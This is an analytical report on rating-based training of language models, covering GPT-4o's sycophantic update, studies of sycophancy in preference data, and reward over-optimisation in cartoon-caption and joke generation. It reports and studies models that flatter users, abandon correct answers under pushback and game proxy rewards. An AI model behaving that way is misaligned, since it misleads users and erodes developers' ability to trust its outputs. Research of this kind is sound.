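The A/B tests could not have served as an independent check because they measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to win. In the simulated-judge experiments, the researchers could see quality fall only because they had a second score that the policy was not trained on. OpenAI's closest equivalent was the opinion of its expert testers, some of whom said the model "felt" slightly off. The company released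 the update anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The two accounts of what the testers said do not quite match. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Four said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to HH each day. Both accounts support the software developer Willison's conclusion that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers.

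### Sycophancy in preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had described the underlying problem 18 months earlier in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. After a model answered a question, they replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 changed its answer 32 per cent of the time and Claude 1.3 86 per cent. Correct answers became wrong more often than the reverse.

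To see whether human preferences encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or funnier, and a statistical model used those features to predict the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Even so, if raters chose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 56 per cent of the time, a policy trained to the optimum at β = 0.1 would choose the more agreeable answer about 92 per cent of the time.

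Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Length and polish probably explain part of that margin, since the correction gave no reasons and the researchers had used another reward model to pick the agreeable answer from 4,096 drafts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the Claude 2 reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

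Human raters also usually preferred the correction that came with an explanation, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and did not hold the mistaken belief themselves. A ChatGPT user rating a reply about their own belief has more reason to favour agreement than they did.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Selecting the highest-scoring of up to 32 drafts, known as best-of-n sampling, made answers less likely to adopt a user's mistakes. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model more often adjusted its feedback to the user's opinion of a text and repeated users' misattributions of poems. The researchers also prompted a model to be sycophantic and used the reward model to select from 4,096 of its answers. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the selected answers were still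 sycophantic, compared with about 25 per cent when a perfect judge of truthfulness selected them.

These results fit OpenAI's explanation, because the data rewarded both agreement and truth, and the outcome depended on the balance between them. But they do not show that preference ratings are the only cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, saved at different stages of training. The base models showed little tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with later training had this tendency. Later training includes training on example answers as well as on preferences.

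### Flattering advice and its effects

Advice about a quarrel usually has no correct answer to check against, unlike a factual misconception. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven chat models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame in a dispute. The community had judged that all of these posters were to blame, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average.

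The researchers then tested how such replies affect people in two experiments. The 1,605 participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the community. Those who read the supportive reply felt 62 per cent more in the right in one experiment and 43 per cent more in the other, and were 28 and 21 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 per cent apologised or admitted fault after a supportive reply, compared with 75 per cent after a critical one. The supportive replies came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, so the tendency predates the April update.

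In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those with the supportive version felt 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. Across the three experiments, participants rated supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were more inclined to use the supportive chatbot again. Training a model on those ratings would therefore reward replies that make people less willing to make amends.

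The third experiment is weaker evidence of harm than it looks. The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user said. Nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. There was also no neutral chatbot, so part of the gap in ratings may reflect dislike of the harsh one. The first two experiments avoid the uncertainty about fault by using disputes with an agreed verdict, but participants had to imagine those disputes. All three experiments measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not what they went on to do.

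### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. OpenAI says these customers wanted more time to switch models for work such as developing creative ideas, and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The GPT-4o they wanted back no longer included the April update, which OpenAI had already rolled back.

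Some users wanted to keep GPT-4o for reasons that had little to do with flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep the model. About 13 per cent described depending on it for work, often after spending a long time learning its quirks and refining prompts. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to it as a companion or something similar. People who lose a useful tool or a source of comfort lose something of value, even if others think the replacement is better.

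It is harder to tell how many people felt this way. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that at least 30.5 per cent of complaints about GPT-5 on that Reddit forum in the week after its release involved emotional engagement. In another study, such engagement made up only 1.8 per cent of ChatGPT use, so people who post complaints are a poor sample of users. Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day by February 2026, when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT. That could still be about 100,000 people, and the percentage understates demand because most users could not choose GPT-4o.

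### Satisfied users and helped users

For some requests, such as a bedtime story, enjoying the response is most of the benefit, so the user's approval is good evidence that it helped. Approval is much weaker evidence when the user wants to know something they cannot yet judge, such as whether a business plan will work or whether they owe a friend an apology.

One remedy is to ask users to rate the advice again later. After the April update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Later ratings would catch bad advice that users followed and regretted, but would miss the harm to a user who never apologises to a friend, loses the friendship and still blames the friend. Detecting such harm requires evidence beyond the user's opinion, such as whether the relationship recovered or whether the business made money, which a chat company rarely has.

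Developers can also test for flattery without outcome data by checking whether a model's assessment of a text changes with the user's stated opinion of it. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 2 an argument about why the sun looks white from space. The model called the argument strong and logically sound when the user claimed to like it, but said it rested on a flawed premise when the user claimed to dislike it. Users learn nothing about a text from praise that changes with their own opinion of it. A developer can run this check on thousands of prompts before release.

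Return visits are especially ambiguous, because someone whose problem is solved may have no reason to come back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 daily ChatGPT users for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused some of this, but people who were already lonely or unwell may also have used it more.

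### OpenAI's new tests and later results

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and fuller release notes. OpenAI's later *Model Release Notes* describe changes in tone, including for small updates in 2026. There is less public evidence on whether a tester's objection would now stop the release of a popular version.

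For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers became 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent for paying users.

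These are large improvements, and the second result shows that they extend beyond a fixed set of prompts. But a sycophancy score is also a proxy, and OpenAI does not say whether the measure it reported was independent of the one it trained on. The commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* warns that such training may eventually teach models to flatter in ways that are harder to notice, though it accepts that less blatant flattery is an improvement for now. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy does not test how people perceive the answers, so a lower score does not show that users find a model more honest.

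Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI updated the model again with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that, by OpenAI's own measure, the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent.

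OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier after complaints that it was too formal. In an announcement quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company promised touches such as "Good question" and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Later experiments have examined whether training a model to sound warm makes it more sycophantic. Commercial pressure also continued. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

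## Training a model on New Yorker caption ratings

Ratings should measure the quality of jokes better than the quality of advice, because a joke works if people find it funny, while advice can please people without helping them. The largest attempt to train a model on joke ratings is *Humor in AI*, by Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024). They used the New Yorker's weekly contest, in which readers submit captions for a cartoon published without one. Their data cover 365 contests over eight years, with 2.2 million captions and 284 million ratings.

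### How the contest collects votes

Voters on the contest's website rate each caption "unfunny", "somewhat funny" or "funny", which count as 1, 2 and 3. The contest exists to find the few good captions among many that fail, and the average rating is only 1.21. At least 79 per cent of voters must have rated a caption with that average "unfunny", because its average would be higher if more than 21 per cent had chosen either of the other ratings.

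Zhang and colleagues report 500,000 to a million ratings a week for about 7,000 captions. Dividing these equally would give each caption between 70 and 140 ratings, and most would go to captions with no chance of winning. The contest instead uses a bandit algorithm. Broadly, this tracks each caption's average rating and how uncertain that average is, and mostly shows voters the captions that could still turn out to be the funniest. Leading captions end up with 1,000 to 5,000 ratings and unlikely ones with fewer than 100.

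The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so a caption with 2,500 votes has an average five times as precise as one with 100. The ranking is therefore reliable at the top and rough further down. A caption whose first few voters happened to dislike it may never get enough votes to recover. Researchers who want dependable averages have to discard many captions. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) required at least 100 votes per caption, which left 11,010 of 18,750.

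### From votes to preference pairs

To get training data for a reward model, Zhang and colleagues paired captions for the same cartoon whose average ratings were at least three standard deviations apart. The standard deviation here measures the uncertainty of the averages, not the spread of individual votes. If individual votes have a spread of 0.5, two captions with 100 votes each need a gap of about 0.21, which is as large as the gap between an average caption and one that every voter called unfunny. With 2,500 votes each, they need a gap of only 0.04.

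The rule makes the labels very clean. If two captions were equally funny, a given one would come out that far ahead by chance only about once in 700 times. Few preference datasets have labels this clean, since most have one to five raters per pair.

But the rule also removes pairs of captions with similar ratings. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs learns to tell a good caption from a poor one, but sees few examples that would teach it to tell a very good caption from a fairly good one. A model that already writes passable captions needs that second distinction to improve. The pairs also omit the size of the gap in ratings and the pattern of votes behind each average. A caption that 20 per cent of voters found funny and the rest unfunny averages 1.4, as does one that 40 per cent found somewhat funny and the rest unfunny, although the first may be the better joke.

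### Reinforcement learning, best-of-n and DPO

Zhang and colleagues used a small open language model to write captions. They used their reward model to train it by PPO and, separately, for best-of-n sampling from the model before PPO training. They also trained a version on the pairs by DPO.

GPT-4 then compared the generated captions with human entries for 91 cartoons. The human captions came from several levels of the ranking, including the top ten, places 200 to 209 and places 1,000 to 1,009. In an overall comparison, the judge decides which of two sets of captions is funnier as a whole. In a best-pick comparison, it chooses the funniest caption from each set and compares those two.

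PPO raised the reward model's score. The captions did not improve correspondingly, though the ranking of the methods varied between comparisons.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall, against lower-ranked human captions | Best-of-n improved the win rate, while PPO barely moved it |
| Against the top ten human captions | PPO did better than best-of-n |
| Best pick | DPO did best, then PPO, then best-of-n |

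Whether best-of-n beat reinforcement learning therefore depends on whether the captions are compared overall or by best pick. A method can lose overall and win on best pick if its captions vary more in quality. Suppose one model's captions have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and another's have an average of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The first model is better overall, but the best of ten captions averages 1.54 for the first and 2.11 for the second. Best pick is the more useful measure for a cartoonist who will read ten suggestions and keep one, while a chat model that gives one answer needs a good average. It is unknown whether differences in how much quality varies explain the results in the table.

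The clearest evidence of over-optimisation comes from one PPO run. As the reward increased, the win rate against the median human caption rose from 17.03 per cent to 24.73 per cent, then fell to 4.95 per cent. These figures correspond to 15.5, 22.5 and 4.5 wins on 91 cartoons, presumably with ties or split verdicts counted as half. With so few cartoons, the rise could easily be due to chance, but the fall is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

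The PPO results in the main comparison come from the best checkpoint, which the researchers found by stopping early. A developer who watched only the reward would have kept training and ended up with the 4.95 per cent model, so the comparison makes PPO look safer than it was. But it may also be unfair to PPO, because the researchers gave the trained model a simpler prompt than the untrained one, which could account for some of PPO's apparent failure to improve on the untrained model.

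### Why the captions got worse

Zhang and colleagues suggest that changing a few words can ruin a joke. Reinforcement learning leads the policy to produce wordings that the preference data do not cover. Two captions from their presentation, both for a cartoon about aliens, illustrate how much wording can matter. One of the top human captions was "Oh sure, now you look at a map." GPT-4o wrote "We travel light-years, and we still need directions". The idea is nearly the same, but the human caption sounds like part of a couple's familiar argument in a car, while GPT-4o's is a remark about space travel.

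This explanation accounts for the difference between PPO and best-of-n on the overall comparisons, because only PPO changes what the model writes. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) also shows that an automatic humour score can be insensitive to wording. A candidate reward for surprising replies in conversation accepted 13 of 50 replies with shuffled words and 12 of 50 witty ones. However, that reward used a formula to compare meanings and was not trained on ratings.

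Nobody seems to have tested the fragility of captions directly, although the contest data would allow it. Each cartoon receives about 6,000 entries, so many people must submit the same joke in slightly different words. If fragility is the cause, votes for these near-duplicates should differ widely, while the reward model should give them similar scores.

Another possible explanation is that the reward model was inaccurate. It chose the right caption in only about 74 per cent of pairs, and almost all of its errors were real mistakes rather than the result of wrong labels, because the three-standard-deviation rule had removed nearly all the doubtful ones. This inaccuracy is enough to explain small gains but not the collapse, because the experiments with a simulated judge showed that errors unrelated to quality slow improvement without reversing it. For the win rate to fall to 5 per cent, the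 reward model must have given higher scores to some kind of bad caption that the policy had learned to write during PPO training.

The judge is another suspect. In the follow-up study *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the earlier benchmark for GPT-4 models at about 67 per cent accuracy in telling a top-ten caption from one ranked around 1,000th. If a judge is right with probability a and its mistakes are random, a true win rate w appears as

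$$w_{\text{seen}} = (1-a) + (2a-1)\,w$$

If a were 0.67, true win rates from 0 to 100 per cent would appear as 33 to 67 per cent, and differences between them would shrink to about a third of their size. A judge that weak could hide a real improvement, so the flat results for PPO are less informative than they look. But it could never produce a win rate of 4.95 per cent. GPT-4 must have been much more consistent when comparing sets of captions than single ones, and it consistently judged the captions PPO produced at the end to be worse.

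The small size of the model writing the captions also matters, because a stronger model would probably have started from a higher level in the 2024 experiment. In *On the Wings of Imagination*, Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran one captioning method on several language models and had GPT-5 compare the captions with top-ten human ones. With GPT-4o, the method won 66 per cent of comparisons. With two 7-billion-parameter models, it won 24 and 10 per cent. But size can't explain why the same model in the 2024 experiment got better and then worse, and Gao and colleagues found that size had little effect on when over-optimisation set in.

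The most likely explanation is therefore ordinary over-optimisation of a mediocre reward model. The problem may have been worse because jokes are fragile, and a caption can stop being funny in many ways while still looking like a caption.

### A cartoon editor and crowd workers

Zhang and colleagues also asked crowd workers, recruited through Prolific, and a former New Yorker cartoon editor to judge some of the captions. The workers separated top captions from middling ones about 60 per cent of the time, while the editor did so in 94 per cent of group comparisons.

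The workers and the editor disagreed far more about captions written by Claude 3 Opus, a leading model of early 2024. The workers preferred Claude's captions to the top ten human captions 35.4 per cent of the time, while the editor preferred them 1.6 per cent of the time.

The gap between the workers and the editor may reflect error rather than a difference in taste. By the formula above, if the editor's 1.6 per cent were correct and the workers erred at random 40 per cent of the time, they would appear to prefer Claude in about 40 per cent of comparisons. They did so slightly less often than that. Their answers are therefore consistent with workers who shared the editor's view but were inattentive or missed some of the jokes. They are also consistent with a third of the workers sincerely preferring Claude's captions. Asking the same workers the same questions twice would help to distinguish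 these explanations.

A developer should pay for fewer, better judges if the workers' answers are noise. But if the answers reflect the workers' taste, the model behind a product for the general public should be trained on them rather than on the editor's judgments.

The editor's verdict also has weaknesses. The editor was presumably Robert Mankoff, who created the contest and co-wrote the paper. An experienced reader might also recognise a model's habits and mark its captions down for them. One set of ten model captions shown by Zhang and colleagues contains "He calls it surfing, I call it stubborn resistance", "He calls it surfing, I call it acquiescing" and a third caption with the same structure. The human captions also had an advantage, because they were the top ten of about 6,000 entries after hundreds of thousands of votes, while Claude's had not been through any such selection.

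### Teaching a model the crowd's ranking

Zhou and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2024 paper, followed it with a study of judging captions rather than writing them. The model was given a cartoon and two human captions, one ranked in the top ten and one ranked between 1,000 and 1,009, and had to pick the one the crowd preferred. A harder version paired captions ranked 30 to 39 with captions ranked 300 to 309.

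The researchers looked for the cause of earlier failures in three places. The first was the model's knowledge of the picture. Errors appeared in 23.5 per cent of GPT-4o's cartoon descriptions, including one in which it mistook a snake swallowing its prey for a turtle. Correcting them raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70 to 73 per cent. The second was the model's understanding of the joke. Explanations written by OpenAI's o1-preview, which a humour expert found convincing more than 85 per cent of the time, raised accuracy to 76 per cent, while GPT-4o's own explanations lowered it to 71 per cent.

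Telling GPT-4o whose taste to imitate made almost no difference. It scored 73.5 per cent both when asked to judge as Mankoff and when given no such instruction. Training it on the crowd's choices worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned it on 5,580 pairs from 279 cartoons and tested it on 100 others.

| | Top ten v. around 1,000th | 30s v. 300s |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, prompted only | 52–71% | 51–58% |
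| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, no explanations | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o with explanations | 84.7% | 63.0% |
| Five human experts, average | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Five human experts, majority vote | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Best expert (Mankoff) | 85.3% | 68.0% |

The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 82.4 per cent in the February 2025 preprint and 84.7 per cent in the published version. The preprint figure is still the one most often cited.

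A few thousand pairs were enough here because the model had already learned a great deal about jokes and mainly had to learn which ones this audience rewards. The comparison with experts is less impressive than it looks because the experts judged only 50 pairs of each kind, so their majority score could easily be off by five points. The tasks also differed, since the researchers asked the experts which caption was funnier, while the model had learned to predict the votes.

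A ranker can also score well without detecting what makes a caption funny, if winning captions differ from the others in simpler ways. According to *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, differences in length and topic inflate the apparent gap between the magazine's chosen finalists and the full pool of entries. Zhou and colleagues' pairs come from the crowd's ranking and may be less affected, but a policy trained against such a ranker would soon exploit any shortcut the ranker used.

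*Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) tried to teach models the reasoning behind caption choices as well as the choices themselves. It trained open models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters in three stages. The models first read discussions and guides by experienced caption writers. They then practised step-by-step analyses of what is odd in the picture and how a caption makes sense of it. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded correct choices, with a bonus for analyses that mentioned the right visual details and followed captionists' advice on style. A model got the bonus only if its choice was correct, which made it harder to earn reward with analysis that only sounded good.

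On an older ranking benchmark from 2023, the largest model's accuracy rose from 56 to 76 per cent, while non-experts scored 66 per cent. On Zhou and colleagues' pairs, it scored only 62.57 per cent, and 50.86 per cent on the harder version, which is no better than guessing. OpenAI's o3, with no special training, scored 69 per cent on the pairs and 55 per cent on the harder version. The trained models most likely did worse on these pairs because their training material came from the older benchmark, and learning the preferences recorded there did little to help them predict the crowd's votes.

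Vural and colleagues see a similar split among people. Their expert captionist got every question right on the older benchmark but scored 60 and 40 per cent on the crowd-ranked pairs. They conclude that experts value originality and craft while crowds prefer accessible captions. That may be true, but the expert's scores are all multiples of 20 per cent, which suggests the test was very small. In the 2025 study, five experts agreed with the crowd much more often.

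### From ranking to writing

Zhou and colleagues propose using their ranker to help models write funnier captions, either to select among drafts or to provide a reward in training, but they did not try either. Their published accuracies allow a rough estimate of how much funnier selection could make the captions.

If the funniness of 6,000 captions follows a bell curve, the top ten lie about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and those around 1,000th place lie about 1.0 above it. If the ranker's score is a caption's funniness plus unrelated error, the score must have a correlation of about 0.56 with funniness to tell the two groups apart 84.7 per cent of the time. With that correlation, the ranker would be right on 66 per cent of the harder pairs, close to the 63 per cent that Zhou and colleagues measured, which gives the assumptions some support.

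A perfect judge picking from all 6,000 captions would choose one about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. The ranker's pick would be 0.56 times as far above the mean, at 2.1 standard deviations, which is roughly level with the 115th-place caption. If it picked from 100 drafts of the same quality as the contest entries, its choice would be about as good as the 485th-place caption. A judge that matches experts on clear-cut pairs could therefore help a writer do much better than the average entrant but still fall far short of winning.

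Even this estimate is too optimistic for reinforcement learning, because it assumes that the ranker's errors stay unrelated to caption quality, and in the PPO experiment they did not. Unlike a ranker used only on captions people have already written, a reward model must also be accurate on whatever captions the policy learns to write.

Since 2024, several systems that write captions and jokes have avoided the problem by not training against a live reward. *HumorGen* (2026) learns from a fixed set of candidate jokes, on the grounds that sampling new ones during training can be unstable for comedy. Shang and colleagues do not train the caption writer on preferences. Their system, HOMER, prompts a model to describe the cartoon, find a clash between two ways of seeing it, and follow chains of association from the objects in it. For a picture of an office meeting with gigantic coffee cups, the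 chain ran from coffee to milk to cow, and the caption was "HR says we can expense a cow now". With GPT-4o as the writer, the win rate against top-ten human captions was 20 per cent when the model was given only the image and 66 per cent with HOMER's steps.

That 66 per cent is hard to reconcile with the editor's 1.6 per cent two years earlier, and better captions probably explain only part of the difference. The judge was GPT-5, which picked the crowd's favourite in 73.5 per cent of pairs of human captions. That test included no captions written by language models, so it can't show whether GPT-5 favours them. Twenty human raters gave HOMER's captions the highest average score among seven AI methods, 3.54 out of 5 on one dataset and 3.31 on the other, but they did not compare them with human captions.

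Some work on reinforcement learning for humour continues. Larson trained a 30-billion-parameter model to be good-humoured in conversation, basing part of the reward on another model's predictions of laughter. The final run clearly raised the combined score, which also covered staying on topic and avoiding repetition. The humour component rose by 0.0092, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set beforehand.

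It remains safer to have a person choose from the captions these systems write. *Hybrid humor* (2026) argues that cartoonists should treat AI captions as suggestions and make the final choice themselves. For that use, the best-pick results from 2024 are more relevant than the overall ones, since a cartoonist can ignore nine bad captions to get one good idea.

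## Predicting which joke an audience will prefer

A reward model that predicts the choices of The New Yorker's voters may fail with other audiences. The makers of a leading system in a 2026 contest for computer-written jokes tested this more directly. They trained the same kind of preference model separately on three audiences and tested each model on the other two.

### The contest

SemEval is a yearly series of contests in language processing. Its 2026 humour task, MWAHAHA, asked for short jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese. Under the rules on SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025) page, each joke had to either include two words that rarely occur together or relate to a given news headline, which made it hard to reuse a joke from the web. The organisers provided no labelled jokes for training.

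In the MWAHAHA contest, people compared two jokes written for the same prompt and chose the funnier one. The organisers took votes from a public web page and from paid raters, and Chiruzzo (2026), in *Submission List, Annotation, and Paper Submission*, told contestants that they could not vote. According to the contest's *Results* page, a Bradley–Terry model turned the votes into ratings like those used in chess, with a 100-point lead meaning a win in about 64 per cent of comparisons.

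Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, report that their system ranked first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. Systems shared a rank when the votes did not separate them, so several could place first. In the forum thread *Clarification Regarding Competition Ranking* (2026), Castro, one of the organisers, told another team that its system had tied for first with eight others. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 1*, report that their own baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, tied for first in every part of the contest. In an earlier round, reported in *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025), the baseline's English rating was 1096 and Tikhonov and Ivanov's was 1081, a gap that corresponds to the baseline winning 52 per cent of comparisons.

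The ranking therefore puts the system among the best of the 37 teams' entries, but it does not show that an elaborate method beats a plain prompt. It also does not show how much the preference model helped, because Tikhonov and Ivanov do not report comparing its choices with random picks from the same drafts. Their tests on existing human votes are more informative.

### Fifty drafts and 17 features

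For each prompt, the system had Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 brainstorm associations and combine them into a total of 50 jokes. It used a form of verbalized sampling to get less typical jokes. A program then removed drafts that broke the rules and kept one joke from each group of near-duplicates.

To choose among the rest, Tikhonov and Ivanov needed features of jokes that could predict votes. They took pairs of jokes that people had already compared and asked a language model for 7 to 10 short descriptions of how the two jokes differed. They then grouped similar descriptions and dropped rare ones, reducing several thousand descriptions to 17 features, including a clear punchline, purposeful wordplay, economy of words, subverted expectations and dark humour.

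A language model then compares two jokes on every feature, giving 1 if the first joke fits it better, 0 if the second does, and a value in between if they are closer. In one of the researchers' examples, the first joke is an exchange about someone who knows all the digits of pi but forgets their order, and the second is about a friend's irrational fear of pi. The first won on natural dialogue, the second on wordplay, and they tied on having a clear punchline. A small regression model learns from human votes how much each feature counts and predicts which joke people will prefer. The system repeats this for many pairs of drafts and combines the results into a ranking.

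When the language model scored each joke separately on the same features instead of comparing the jokes, accuracy on held-out votes fell from 83 to 63 per cent on one dataset, from 64 to 58 on another and from 77 to 45 on the third. An ordinary reward model also scores each answer separately, so one trained on the same votes might not reach the higher figures.

### Transfer between audiences

The three datasets record the choices of different people. The first comes from upvotes and downvotes on jokes posted to Reddit. For the second, paid raters recruited through Scale AI judged both human-written and generated jokes. The third comes from Humor Arena, a website the researchers built, where visitors made 2,543 comparisons of generated one-liners. Each row below shows a preference model trained on one dataset, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

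| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on paid raters | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The Reddit model was the most accurate on its own audience but little better than chance on the others. The model trained on paid raters did better on Reddit than on its own data, which suggests that the paid raters' choices were harder to predict. It is therefore fairer to compare each model with the best one for the audience being tested. On Humor Arena, the best model scored 27 points above chance, the paid-rater model 16 (about 60 per cent as much) and the Reddit model 1.

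The asymmetry in transfer suggests that the Reddit model relied on something that predicts Reddit votes but has little to do with what other people find funny. If the audiences only had different tastes, one would expect transfer to be about equally poor in both directions. Tikhonov and Ivanov warn that Reddit votes also depend on when a joke appeared and how many people saw it. Their fitting method may have made the problem worse, because it drops features that add little to the others. If a Reddit habit correlated with a widely liked quality, the method could have kept only the habit.

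The datasets differ in their jokes as well as their voters, since Reddit users wrote the Reddit jokes and language models wrote all of Humor Arena's. A feature that separates good jokes from bad ones on Reddit may appear in nearly every generated one-liner, so it would not help predict which of those people prefer, even if the voters were the same. The table measures transfer between whole datasets, so some of the losses may come from differences in the jokes rather than in taste.

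For a developer, the cost is the same whatever the cause. Suppose that the funniness of drafts and the preference model's scores both follow bell curves with correlation ρ. The model then orders a random pair correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The Humor Arena model's accuracy of 77 per cent implies a correlation of 0.75 between its scores and the audience's preferences. The best of 50 drafts is about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so the model's pick would be about 0.75 × 2.25 = 1.7 standard deviations above it. For the same audience, the paid-rater model's pick would be 1.1 above average, and the Reddit model's would be less than 0.1 above, hardly better than a single draft chosen at random. This calculation counts every vote as correct, so the real gains for the two better models are probably somewhat larger.

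A single humour reward trained on all available votes would favour whichever audience supplied the most, just as pooling divided raters favours the majority. Reddit votes are plentiful and free, so Reddit's audience would be likely to dominate. In these results, a developer building a joke model for the general public would have done better with the paid comparisons. Tikhonov and Ivanov do not report a model trained on all three datasets together, which would directly test a single reward. For the contest, they used the Humor Arena votes as the best available stand-in for its voters.

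### A judge that scored below chance

Tikhonov and Ivanov also tested a plain LLM judge, a language model prompted to pick the better of two jokes without the 17 features. It matched people on 41 per cent of Reddit pairs, 32 per cent of the paid raters' pairs and 37 per cent of Humor Arena pairs. Taken literally, these below-chance results would mean that the judge's choices tracked people's preferences in reverse. Reversing its choices would have given 68 per cent on the paid raters' pairs, compared with the trained model's 64.

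More likely, the judge often failed to name a winner and the researchers counted this as an error. They report discarding Humor Arena votes in which people called both jokes good or both bad, but don't say how they treated ties or refusals by the judge. If the judge named no winner on at least 18 per cent of Reddit pairs, 36 per cent of the paid raters' pairs and 26 per cent of Humor Arena pairs, it was right at least half the time on the rest. That is plausible, since *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) found that simple comparison prompts produced spurious ties between jokes. Until someone publishes the judge's individual answers, its scores are not evidence that LLM judges have bad taste, and the trained model's lead of 32 to 42 points over it means little.

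### How often raters agree

Individual raters often disagree about jokes, though published figures can overstate or understate their agreement. In the *HumorGen* study, three volunteers compared 60 pairs of jokes about news headlines, and all three made the same choice in 19 pairs (31.7 per cent). If they had to pick a winner each time, three people choosing at random would all agree on about 15 pairs (25 per cent), so the volunteers' agreement was barely distinguishable from chance.

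Ajayi and Mitra, who also ran the *HumorGen* study, had three people compare 90 pairs and reported Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

An alpha of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.42 for all three raters together and ranged from 0.33 to 0.45 for any two of them, which researchers usually call moderate. However, Ajayi and Mitra computed it on the name of the model that wrote the winning joke. With nine models winning equally often, two names drawn at random from the whole study would differ eight times in nine. But each pair of jokes offers only two names, so two raters tossing coins would name the same model half the time, and their alpha would be 1 − (1/2)/(8/9) = 0.44. If raters always had to choose a winner, an alpha of 0.42 could therefore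 reflect no agreement beyond chance. An alpha of 0.42 computed on which of the two jokes won would have meant that two raters agreed on about 71 per cent of pairs of jokes.

Both studies deliberately used pairs of reasonably good jokes, which are a severe test. People would surely agree more often when comparing a good joke with a failed one, but a reward model has to separate close pairs like these to improve an already competent joke writer.

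### LLM judges of jokes

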